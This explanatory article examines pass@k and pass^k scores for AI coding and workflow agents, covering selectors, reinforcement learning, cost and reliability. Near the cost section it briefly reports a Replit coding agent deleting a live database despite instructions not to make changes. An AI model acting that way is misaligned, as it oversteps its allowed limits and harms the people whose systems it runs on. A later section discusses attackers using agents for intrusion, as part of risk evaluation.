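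Claude Opus 4.7 had six trials in each of eight configurations, which combined two effort levels (High and xHigh) with four setups. One setup added a tool for operating the finished application in a browser. Two others added instructions to make the application look good, one as part of a long system prompt and the other in a single paragraph. The pass@3 and pass^3 figures are calculated from the number of passes.

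| Setup | High: passes | pass@3 | pass^3 | xHigh: passes | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 of 6 | 80% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Browser tool | 3 of 6 | 95% | 5% | 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Long design prompt | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0% | 4 of 6 | 100% | 20% |
| Short design prompt | 1 of 6 | 50% | 0% | 1 of 6 | 50% | 0% |

In the basic setup, more effort raised pass@3 from 80% to 100% and pass^3 from 0% to 100%, and it added 9% to the cost. Across the first three setups, passes rose from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18.

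The browser tool made little or no difference to the number of passes but raised the median cost by 42% at High and 68% at xHigh. Most failures happened when the evaluator tried to install the application or package it to run on a server, and a tool for inspecting the running interface can't detect those failures.

Asking for a better-looking application made the results less reliable. At xHigh, the long design prompt left pass@3 at 100% but lowered pass^3 from 100% to 20%. Two of the six trials failed, both on dragging cards between columns, which is harder to get right in an elaborate, animated interface. The short prompt lowered both scores, and more effort didn't help. However, two failures in six trials could easily be chance, and the short-prompt trials ran several weeks after the others.

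The effort result is much stronger statistically, but it covers only one task, one model and one evaluator, so it doesn't show what effort does on a whole benchmark. Mehta attributes the improvement to more deliberation, but the cause is uncertain because in the basic setup the xHigh trials produced about as many output tokens as the High ones. Bi and colleagues found much less benefit on their 90 cases. Raising the effort of Luna and Sol improved their pass rates by only 2 to 4 points and took 1.5 to 4 times as long. They ran the higher settings only once per case, so their results don't show whether the small gain was in pass@3 or pass^3.

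### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a long-debated example of a change that moves one score and not another. In the most common version for mathematics and code, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to correct ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models had the higher pass@1, but the original models had the higher pass@k when k was large. The paper concluded that the training made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also made it lose the ability to produce some others.

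For example, suppose that before training, a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in one half of a hypothetical benchmark and a 2% chance of solving each task in the other half. Training raises the 30% to 90% and lowers the 2% to zero.

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@256 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0% | 35.8% | 99.7% | 1.4% |
| After training | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 36.5% |

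The trained model is better on every score a typical user would care about, but the original model is ahead on pass@k from k = 7 onwards. How much this loss matters in practice depends on whether anyone would make seven or more attempts and could recognise the one that worked.

Later work found an exception to this pattern. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the limit of what a model could solve, gave the model a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for models from three families. This is compatible with the 2025 result because the teacher supplied solutions that the model was unlikely to find by itself.

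Agents that use tools may differ from models that answer in one reply. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained agent's lead over the original grew as k increased, the reverse of the 2025 pattern. It attributes this to tasks that require a sequence of steps the original model can hardly ever put together, however often it tries. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with small Qwen3 models. The trained agents stayed ahead for k up to 128 on several kinds of task, including programming and command-line work.

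But the lead depended on how many turns the harness allowed an agent in each trial. In the programming tasks, an agent could submit a program, see which unit tests failed and revise it, for up to ten turns. The table gives pass@8 for the larger of the two models.

| Share of the ten turns allowed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.8% | 51.6% | 54.6% | 56.8% |
| Trained with all ten turns | 31.5% | 54.5% | 60.8% | 66.5% |
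| Trained with varying limits | 45.5% | 59.8% | 64.6% | 66.8% |

Standard training raised pass@8 by almost 10 points when the agent had all ten turns, but lowered it by 11 points when the agent had a quarter of them. Zhu and colleagues concluded that training had mainly taught the agent to recover from mistakes, which takes turns. In experiments with the smaller model, they gave the original and trained versions the same partly finished programs, and the trained version wrote the better next attempt in only 46.8% of cases. When they first inserted an error into the program, it did so in 67.3% of cases. Varying the turn limit during training removed the disadvantage at short limits and kept the gain at long ones.

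There is less evidence from full coding agents on real bug reports, and it covers only small values of k. In the *Nemotron-Cascade 2* model report (2026), reinforcement learning on code repair raised pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified from 41.9% to 44.3% and pass@4 from 55.2% to 57.4% in one harness. In another harness, OpenHands, the gains were 1.0 and 0.8 points, which is little more than noise on 500 tasks.

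Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, found larger effects. They trained a Qwen3-Coder model in mini-SWE-agent on 230 of the SWE-bench Verified issues and tested it on the other 270. They first trained it to imitate selected recorded attempts, giving extra weight to those that had explored different places in the code. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct fixes and tests that could detect faulty fixes.

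| Stage | First attempt passes | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 46.7% |
| After imitation | 35.2% | 51.1% |
| After reinforcement learning for correct fixes only | 39.6% | 56.7% |
| After reinforcement learning for fixes and tests | 43.0% | 60.7% |

Even reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct fixes raised pass@8 slightly more than the success rate of first attempts. This is evidence against a trade-off at k = 8, though the 2025 result was about much larger values of k. The two scores also aren't strictly comparable, because the first attempt always used the most likely token and the other seven used random sampling.

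The paper's figures for choosing one of the eight attempts at random give a fairer average, which rose from 26.0% for the original model to 36.0% after both stages. Combined with pass@8, this means that on issues it solved at least once, the original model passed an average of 4.5 of its eight attempts and the trained model 4.7. The improvement therefore came mostly from solving more issues at least once and only slightly from solving them more consistently. Mohsin and colleagues don't report pass^8, so the number of issues solved on every attempt could have changed by more or less than this average suggests.

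## What does a high pass@k show, and who picks the successful attempt?

Mohsin and colleagues' trained agent solved 60.7% of its test issues at least once in eight attempts. To submit a working fix for all of those issues, a developer would have to recognise a correct patch among the eight attempts at each one.

A high pass@k shows that an agent can usually produce at least one passing solution in k attempts. A benchmark's hidden tests identify that solution, but a developer with a new bug usually needs another selector, or way to choose which attempt to submit. This could be the project's existing tests, a second model or the developer's own reading of the code. *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* describes how Codex, for example, can run up to four attempts at a task and leave a person to compare them.

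A low pass@k is easier to interpret than a high one, because even a perfect selector can't pick a correct fix if no attempt produced one. On SWE Atlas, Raghavendra and colleagues found that many models struggled with roughly half of the tasks even with three attempts.

### A selector that accepts some wrong code

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, so its pass@5 is 83.2%.

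Now suppose a selector accepts every correct attempt but also 20% of the wrong ones. The developer submits one of the accepted attempts at random, or nothing if the selector rejects all five. The chance of submitting a correct solution takes three steps to calculate:

1. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability 0.3, and wrong but accepted with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The selector therefore accepts 44% of attempts.
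2. Of the attempts it accepts, 0.3/0.44, or 68.2%, are correct.
3. The chance that it accepts at least one of the five is 1 − 0.56⁵, or 94.5%. Multiplying this by 68.2% gives 64.4%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula. If the selector accepts a share t of correct attempts and a share f of wrong ones, it accepts any given attempt with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), and:

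chance of a correct submission = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The table shows how this compares with pass@k in the example.

| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 30.0% | 51.0% | 65.7% | 83.2% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Correct submission | 30.0% | 46.8% | 56.2% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 68.2% |

More attempts make it more likely that the selector accepts something, but they don't change the 68.2% chance that an accepted attempt is correct. The success rate therefore levels off at 68.2% while pass@k approaches 100%. With five attempts, there is an 18.8% chance that the developer has a correct solution but submits a wrong one.

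This ceiling is lower on harder tasks. If p is 0.05 and the selector is the same, only 20.8% of accepted attempts are correct, because there are many more wrong attempts to accept by mistake. With fifty attempts, pass@50 would be 92.3%, but the success rate would be 20.8%. An imperfect selector therefore does worst on the tasks where repeated attempts raise pass@k the most.

Like the pass@k formula, this one assumes independent attempts with the same p. It also assumes that the selector's mistakes are independent, so accepting one wrong attempt doesn't make it more likely to accept another. In practice, several attempts may share a mistake that the selector can't detect. Iyengar deals with this by giving each task its own values of p, t and f, applying the formula to each task and averaging the results.

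A selector's average error rate is not enough to predict how well it will work. Suppose the selector accepts all wrong attempts on a fifth of the tasks and none on the rest, so that it accepts 20% of wrong attempts overall. With p at 0.3 on every task, the success rate after five attempts is 72.6%, compared with 64.4% for a selector that accepts 20% of wrong attempts on every task.

Real selectors also reject some correct attempts, which matters most when there are few attempts to choose from. Iyengar examined a language model that judged patches from a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. With a single attempt per task, submitting the patch only if the model rated it above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's planning method used no selector for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter threshold for four or more.

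### How much of the gap do real selectors recover?

One way to measure a selector is by how much of the gap between pass@1 and pass@k it recovers. In the worked example, pass@1 is 30%, pass@5 is 83.2% and the selector reaches 64.4%, so it recovers 65% of the gap. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure under the name oracle-gap recovery.

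When k is large, the gap between pass@k and the success rate of the selected answer can be very large. Iyengar analysed a public set of 10,000 answers per problem from a small Llama 3 model from 2024. At least one answer was correct on 98% of the mathematics problems, but the most common answer was correct on only about 43%.

The next table covers coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, with results from Sunkaraneni and colleagues and three other papers from 2026. "One attempt" is the average success rate without a selector.

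| Patches for each task | Selector | One attempt | Selected | At least one passes | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from GPT-5.4 nano | Model judgments, then comparisons in pairs | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| 16 from Qwen3-Coder | Tests written by another agent | 39.6% | 49.0% | 65.6% | 36% |
| 16 from Qwen3-Coder | Model rating each patch | 39.6% | 50.2% | 65.6% | 41% |
| 16 from Qwen3-Coder | Checklist written by another agent | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
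| 6, from different systems | Existing tests, then a vote | 77.6% | 78.4% | 88.6% | 7% |
| 6, from different systems | PatchFusion | 77.6% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 69% |
| 3, from different models | Model rating each attempt | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The project's existing tests are the easiest selector for most developers to set up, but they improved the least on random choice. In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) took one patch per bug from each of six systems on the public leaderboard. They discarded patches that failed the existing tests, then chose the identical patch submitted by the most systems. This solved 392 of the 500 bugs, compared with an expected 388 from choosing at random. Existing tests check that old behaviour still works, so a patch can pass all of them without fixing the bug.

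The same method worked much better on Defects4J, a set of 371 Java bugs, with ten patches per bug written by a single model. For 84 bugs, it found a patch that passed the benchmark's tests, compared with about 47 by chance. Roughly half of all the candidate patches didn't compile, and tests easily remove such patches. Coding agents can run their code before submitting it, so they probably leave fewer obvious failures for the tests to catch.

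Writing new tests for each bug helps more. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the codebase and write tests for the reported issue, which recovered 36% of the gap. Such tests have to run without errors and distinguish good patches from bad ones. The agents in the finite element study often failed at this when they checked their own work.

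Their best selector was a checklist. Sonnet 4.5 again explored the codebase, but this time it listed what a good fix should do and which parts of the code it should change. GPT-5 then marked each patch against the list without running any code, and the patch with the highest weighted score won. The checklist recovered 56% of the gap for Qwen3-Coder and 63% for a weaker model, Qwen3-32B. However, both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are stronger than the models that wrote the patches, so a developer with access to Sonnet 4.5 might do better by asking it to fix the bug.

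Visible tests may also become less useful as models improve. Iyengar used a larger set of tests to find wrong programs that had passed the original tests in HumanEval, the 164 short problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. The programs were single functions, so these percentages don't apply to coding agents, though the same problem could affect them.

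### Choosing by comparison

*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, divides selectors into those that score each attempt separately and those that compare attempts with one another. Scoring takes fewer model calls than comparing, but the scores are only useful if a given score means the same thing for different patches. Comparing attempts avoids this problem.

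Sunkaraneni and colleagues combined individual verdicts with pairwise comparisons. They first had a model judge several times whether each patch fixed the issue, and discarded patches with too few favourable verdicts. The model then compared the remaining patches in pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, and a patch won only if the model preferred it both times. They submitted the patch with the most wins.

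This recovered 78% of the gap for GPT-5.4 nano, the highest share in the table. The exact share is uncertain because the 67.0% score for one attempt comes from a separate run. The share would be 75% if the eight attempts averaged 68.5%, and 81% if they averaged 65.5%.

The same approach did much worse on patches from Qwen3.6-27B, recovering 24% of the gap. When the selector could also look at the codebase, it recovered 40%. Given one correct and one wrong patch, it preferred the correct one about 54% of the time without the codebase and 59% with it, counting ties as half. Pass@k was 79.2% in both cases because the patches were the same. Pass@k therefore doesn't measure how hard it is to find the correct attempt.

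PatchFusion, Yang and colleagues' method, compares the text of the submitted patches without running tests or a model. It groups patches that change the same files and use similar names, then picks a representative patch from the leading group. Finally, it tries to rebuild that patch from edits that appear in at least two of the submissions.

This last step can produce a fix that none of the systems submitted. In one bug, a Django command opened a database shell without the user's environment settings. The fix needed changes in two places. Three of the six systems made one change and three made the other, so all six patches failed. PatchFusion combined the two changes and solved the bug.

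Because PatchFusion also rebuilds patches, "gap recovered" slightly overstates how well it selects them. Without the rebuilding step, it solved 421 bugs instead of 426, which would be 60% of the gap. It also worked from patches by six different systems, whereas pass@k usually describes repeated attempts by one agent. Given two patches per bug from a single model on Defects4J, it solved 68% of the bugs that at least one patch solved, but given ten per bug, it solved only 58%.

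Mixing models can also make a selector look more useful than it is. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a 78.2% success rate when choosing among one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. But Opus 4.5, the best of the three, scored 76.8% alone, so running and judging three attempts solved only seven more tasks out of 500.

Training a model to choose patches can produce larger gains. *SWE-World* (2026) trained one to predict each patch's test results. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised an agent's success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier trained selectors reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts, and one stopped improving after about five attempts. *SWE-Master* (2026) also selected patches by simulated test results and found that the success rate stayed close to pass@k as the number of attempts grew.

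*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports that its agent solved 334 to 343 of the 500 tasks in single attempts and 408 at least once in eight attempts. The complete system, which submits one patch per task, solved 374, about halfway between the single-attempt scores and 408.

Even a good selector can help only on mixed tasks, where some attempts pass and others fail. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) ran three models 16 times on each task and found that about half of the tasks had the same result every time. A selector based on signals from inside the models raised success by about 5 points on the mixed tasks, but by only 2.2 to 2.9 points overall.

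### The cost of extra attempts

Pass@k doesn't include the cost of making k attempts. A developer can reduce that cost by stopping at the first attempt that the selector accepts. In the worked example, this takes an average of 2.1 attempts instead of five. The success rate stays at 64.4% because the first accepted attempt is as likely to be correct as any other accepted attempt. Iyengar found savings of 5% to 25% from early stopping in a simulation based on programming contest problems. But early stopping doesn't work with selectors that compare all the attempts.

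Eight attempts by a cheap model can cost as much as one by an expensive model. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report a success rate of 76.2% at $1.10 per task for GPT-5.4 nano with three comparisons per pair of patches. They cite 76.4% at $1.05 per task for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.5. The test conditions differed, but these results give little reason to expect large savings from repeated attempts by the smaller model.

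*SWE-Replay* (2026) starts some attempts from the middle of earlier ones, which cut costs by up to 17.4% on SWE-bench Verified without reducing the success rate. Attempts that share a beginning aren't independent, so the usual pass@k formula doesn't apply to them.

Selecting a patch also takes time. Yang and colleagues estimate that running the existing tests on every patch takes more than six minutes per bug, compared with about three milliseconds for PatchFusion's decision. If a person picks the patch, most of the time probably goes to reading several patches that all look reasonable.

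Failed attempts can also do damage. A benchmark resets the environment after each trial, and a developer can get similar protection by running each attempt in a separate copy of the project. This isn't possible when an agent works directly on a live system. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to make changes, as *build for reliability* recounts.

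The formula for at least one success in k attempts also gives the chance of at least one accident. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing serious damage, five attempts have a 4.9% chance. Pass@k counts a failed attempt that deletes a database the same as one that changes nothing, and the task still counts as solved if another attempt passes. Rabanser and colleagues treat the severity of failures as a separate dimension of reliability for this reason.

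### Is pass@k "mostly bunk"?

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in a January 2026 blog post, *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, that the score makes weak agents look good. He compares an agent to a twenty-sided die that passes when it lands on 20. The die passes 5% of the time, but its pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. A six-sided die that has to land on 6 has a pass@3 of 42% (the post gives 45%) and a pass@10 of 84%. If an agent has any chance of passing a task, a large enough k will bring its score on that task close to 100%.

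Brooker also objects that pass@k doesn't match how people judge their tools. Someone who tries an agent ten times and succeeds once is likely to conclude that the agent doesn't work. People often need several steps in a row to succeed, and Brooker considers pass^k a much better score for that.

The post makes an exception for simple tasks with a reliable automatic check and no person involved. In these cases, each extra attempt adds a fixed cost but multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 1 − p. If p is 0.3, going from one attempt to ten lowers that chance from 70% to 2.8%. A developer who already has a failing test that fully describes the bug is close to this situation.

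Without such a check, even knowing when to retry is hard. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied an airline customer service agent that sometimes broke company policy. These violations produced no error message, so the operator had no signal to retry.

The dice comparison is correct for a single task, but a benchmark can include tasks that an agent has almost no chance of solving, as in the *SWE-agent* runs. GPT-5.4 nano's pass@8 was 79.0%, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that doubling the attempts to 16 raised the score only to 79.2%. Iyengar also notes that 26 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks were solved by none of 175 systems submitted to the leaderboard. So on a difficult benchmark, a modest k can't make just any agent look good. The objection is stronger when k is in the hundreds, or when the grader accepts some wrong answers, because extra attempts give it more chances to do so.

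Another defence of pass@k is that it helps developers decide what to improve. A developer's glossary entry, *pass@k*, describes a model with a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 80%. Better selection among its attempts might help that model. If both scores were 30%, only a stronger model or a better harness would help.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues' system failed on 118 of the 500 tasks. On 105 of these, none of the eight patches was correct, so a better selector could have gained at most 13 tasks. With Qwen3-Coder and the checklist, by contrast, at least one of the 16 patches was correct in about a quarter of the failures. Pass@k also gives a rough idea of how much an agent could learn from its own successes, because the reinforcement learning described in the previous section needs at least one correct attempt to reward.

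The score can also show which agent would gain most from retries. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts to repair security flaws in each of 250 tasks.

| Agent | Passed all four | Mixed results | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 44 | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 132 | 66 | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92 | 92 | 73.6% |

Astra and Opus 5.5 were within three points of each other on pass@1. A team with a reliable way to check repairs has reason to prefer Opus 5.5, which solved 16 more tasks than Astra in at least one attempt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored slightly higher than Astra on pass@4, even though its pass@1 was 6.6 points lower. But it also failed some attempts on half of the tasks it solved at least once, so it depends on a good selector much more than Astra does.

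*Don't Pass@k*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, argues that pass@k often produces unstable rankings when there are few trials. It recommends estimating each model's underlying chance of success and the uncertainty around it. This would compare models more dependably, but an average chance of success still doesn't show how many tasks an agent can solve with retries.

Brooker's objection is therefore convincing when someone presents pass@k as the success rate users will experience, but weaker when developers use it as an upper limit on what selecting among attempts could achieve.

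### When one success is enough

For some harmful uses of coding agents, pass@k may be the more realistic score. An attacker using an agent to break into a computer system, for example, needs only one working method. The attacker can usually tell immediately from the target system's response whether an attempt has worked, and so doesn't need a separate way to pick out the successful one.

If an agent has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, its pass@1 is 2% but its pass@100 is 86.7%. An evaluator who reported only pass@1 would badly understate the danger from an attacker who can make a hundred attempts. Pass^k would be even more misleading, since the attacker needs only one success. The right k depends on how many attempts an attacker could make, which may be far more than the evaluator can run. With ten trials of this agent, an evaluator would see no successes 82% of the time.

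Pass@k can also overstate the danger. A failed attack may alert the defenders or lock the attacker out, which limits the number of attempts. Repeated attempts on the same target may all fail for the same reason, for example because the owner has already fixed the flaw the agent is trying to exploit. If the attacker can't easily tell whether an attempt has worked, as with malicious code meant to run unseen on someone else's machine, they face the same selection problem as a developer without tests.

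## What does pass^k show about reliability, and what does it miss?

Pass^k describes the situation of someone who leaves an agent to work unattended and may be unable to tolerate even one failure, provided that the task is exactly the same in every run. It doesn't describe the situation of an attacker, who may need only one success.

Suppose an agent regenerates the same configuration files every night. If it has a 99% chance of success each night, it has a 74% chance of getting through a 30-day month without a failure and a 2.6% chance of getting through a year. To have a 90% chance of getting through a year, its chance of failure each night could be no more than about 1 in 3,500.

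Inconsistency matters more when nobody checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite being inconsistent because a person reviews their suggestions, so a bad one is merely annoying. A pipeline that tests and releases software automatically has no reviewer to catch it. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but isn't acceptable working alone.

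Consistency also helps people decide beforehand which tasks to delegate. Agent A from the earlier example always passes six of its ten tasks and never passes the other four, while agent B has a 65% chance of passing each. If those ten tasks are recurring jobs, a team can try agent A on each job a few times, hand over the six it can do and keep the other four. No job is safe to hand over to agent B, because it fails each one 35% of the time on average. The team needs the results for each task to choose which jobs to delegate, because pass^k only indicates how many are likely to be safe.

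### Eight runs of one task, or eight different tasks

It is easy to misread pass^8 as the chance that an agent will complete eight different tasks. The two can be very far apart:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One task, repeated eight times (pass^8) | 60% | 3.2% |
| Eight tasks drawn independently at random, each run once | 1.7% | 3.2% |

In the first row, the task is drawn only once, so agent A passes all eight times if that task is one of its six. In the second row, every draw has a 40% chance of producing a task that A can't do, so A's chance of completing all eight is 0.6⁸. Agent B has the same chance on every task, so its chance of completing all eight is the same in both rows.

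For tasks drawn this way, the chance of completing all k is pass@1 raised to the power k. The same calculation would be wrong as an estimate of pass^k. Pass^k is never lower than this figure, so reading pass^k as the chance of completing k such tasks overstates that chance for any agent whose success rate varies across tasks.

Brooker's post recommends pass^k for people who need several steps in a row to succeed. This works only if the steps are equally difficult for the agent. The steps of a real project are usually different tasks, so the chance of completing all of them depends on the agent's chance on each one, and agent A will fail the project if there is a single step it can't do.

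When a person gives an agent many different tasks and runs each once, pass@1 is the share they can expect it to complete. Over 100 tasks, agent A would complete 60 on average and agent B 65. If the tasks are drawn at random, the variation in these totals also depends only on pass@1, so the person can't use them to judge how consistent either agent is on a given task. Agent B is the better choice for this person, unless they can learn to recognise the tasks that A fails and stop sending them.

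### How large should k be?

A larger k makes pass^k a stricter standard. The table shows how much a single task adds to pass^k at different per-trial success probabilities.

| Chance of success | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 51.2% | 16.8% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 72.9% | 43.0% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 95% | 85.7% | 66.3% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 99% | 97.0% | 92.3% | 81.8% |

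A task that the agent passes four times out of five gets about half credit when k is 3 and almost none when k is 20. At k = 20, the score is close to a count of the tasks on which the agent nearly always succeeds. The right k depends on how many runs in a row must succeed. A developer who reruns a task two or three times a week has little use for pass^20, while even k = 20 is lenient for the nightly job above.

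Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* shows how far pass^k can drop at large k. Microsoft ran each model 20 times on each of 507 business workflows, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to a program. GPT-5.4 scored 65.36% on pass@1 and 25.25% on pass^20, though none of the workflows involved writing code.

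The agent passed 128 workflows, about a quarter of the total, in all 20 trials. It failed 45 every time and had mixed results on the other 334. The drop comes from those mixed results and doesn't mean that the agent got worse as it went along, since every trial was a fresh start. The agent's chance of completing 20 different randomly drawn workflows in a row is much lower than a quarter, at about 0.02%.

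*One Success Isn't Reliability*, the paper on the benchmark, now includes newer models. The pass^20 scores in the table are calculated directly from the number of workflows each model passed every time.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Passed all 20 | Mixed | Failed all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
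| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Some of these figures differ from the paper's. The paper reports 30.62% for GPT-5.4 because it uses the shortcut (c/n)^k, which overestimates pass^k. But its 47.53% for Claude Opus 5 is the plain count, 241 out of 507, so the two reported scores aren't comparable. Using the plain counts for both models avoids this problem.

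Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have pass@1 scores too close to distinguish, given margins of error of more than three points on each. But Opus had almost twice as many workflows that it passed in every trial. About 71% of its successful trials were on workflows that it never failed, compared with 39% for GPT-5.4.

GPT-6 Astra trailed GPT-5.4 by 7 points on pass@1 but passed all 20 trials on 103 more workflows. Astra would be the better choice for a company that wants to automate particular workflows and can test each one first, but GPT-5.4 would be better for an employee who gives the agent a different workflow each time.

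Some of the workflows that passed all 20 trials probably have a nonzero failure rate, since a workflow with a 90% chance of success on each trial passes all 20 about 12% of the time.

### Dividing pass^k by pass@1

Some researchers divide pass^k by pass@1 to separate consistency from overall success. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) does this for customer service agents working in five languages used in Southeast Asia, and calls the result robustness.

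The ratio of pass^k to the average single-trial score is the chance that an agent that has just passed a randomly chosen task will also pass the next k − 1 trials of that task. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* reports two runs of a coding agent, Qwen3.7 Max in mini-SWE-agent, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The runs scored 70.6% and 72.8%, and the agent passed 66.4% of the tasks both times. Dividing 66.4% by the average score gives 93%, so a developer who saw this agent pass a task once could be fairly confident that it would pass again.

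But the ratio ignores how many tasks the agent can do. An agent that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others gets 100%. On the business workflows, GPT-6 Astra's ratio is 78% and Claude Opus 5's is 71%, even though Opus 5 is higher on both scores used to calculate it. Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 32% of its trials, but its ratio of 43% is higher than GPT-5.4's 39%.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they translated the whole task into the local language, including the tools, company policies and records. With three trials per task, Qwen3-235B had the lowest pass@1 but the highest average ratio, at 0.63, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 for the other two models. These differences are too small to matter much, but Nguyen and colleagues rightly warn that a high ratio doesn't indicate high task quality.

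The ratio of pass^3 to pass@1 can rise when an agent gets worse, so it can be misleading on its own. Suppose an agent always passes one task and passes another half the time. Its pass@1 is 75%, its pass^3 is 56.25% and the ratio is 75%. If an update makes it fail the second task every time, both scores fall to 50% and the ratio rises to 100%.

### Longer tasks

A pass^k score from short tasks gives little information about performance on long ones. In the simplest model, a task is a series of equal stretches of work, each with the same independent chance of going wrong. Doubling the task's length then has the same effect as doubling k. An agent with a 95% chance of passing a short task has a 66% chance of passing it eight times in a row. For a task twice as long, that chance falls to 44%, the same as for 16 passes in a row on the short one.

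*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten models with downloadable weights on 396 tasks, with three trials each. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them. Its partial-credit score, from 0 to 1, gives an agent credit for each part of a task it completes.

| Time for a person | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1, all tasks | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
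| Partial credit, software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Partial credit fell by half from the shortest software tasks to the longest, but barely changed with length on document tasks. This is probably because the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how much work it takes an agent. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take a person about as long need 15 to 25.

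The models' ranking also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest pass@1 on the shortest tasks (94.9%) but only the fourth highest on the longest (66.7%).

Khanal and colleagues define a curve that tracks pass^k as tasks get longer, but their results tables give pass@1 and partial credit instead. Since pass^k can't exceed pass@1, the average pass^3 on the longest tasks was at most 52%, but its exact value is unknown.

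The paper also concludes that success declines faster with task length than the simple model predicts, because an agent that makes one mistake tends to persist with it. That explanation is plausible, but the paper's numbers don't support the conclusion very well. If the 30-to-120-minute tasks are about four times as long as the shortest ones, as the paper assumes, eight of the ten language models did better on them than the simple model predicts.

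Their variance amplification factor can't replace pass^k either. It compares how much results vary on long and short tasks, and they find it is highest for the strongest models. But pass-or-fail results vary most when the pass rate is near 50%, so the factor mostly follows from the pass rates. For example, Qwen3 32B passed 72.7% of trials on the shorter tasks and 48.8% on the longer ones, and those two rates alone give a factor of 1.26, the same value as in the paper.

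### Other words, other conditions

In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pass^k fits this definition, with k trials as the period, but the conditions are narrow because every trial uses the same prompt, files and tools. Even a nightly job on a real project rarely meets them, because the code changes daily.

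Rabanser and colleagues surveyed fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided reliability into four dimensions:

- consistency: whether the system behaves the same way under the same conditions
- robustness: whether it copes when conditions change
- predictability: whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety: how much harm its failures do

The paper proposes twelve measures across these dimensions. Pass^k belongs under consistency, in the part that concerns results. The other parts are whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of time and money each time.

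The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of airline customer service. To measure robustness, they reworded each request five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. They divided the success rate under each change by the normal success rate.

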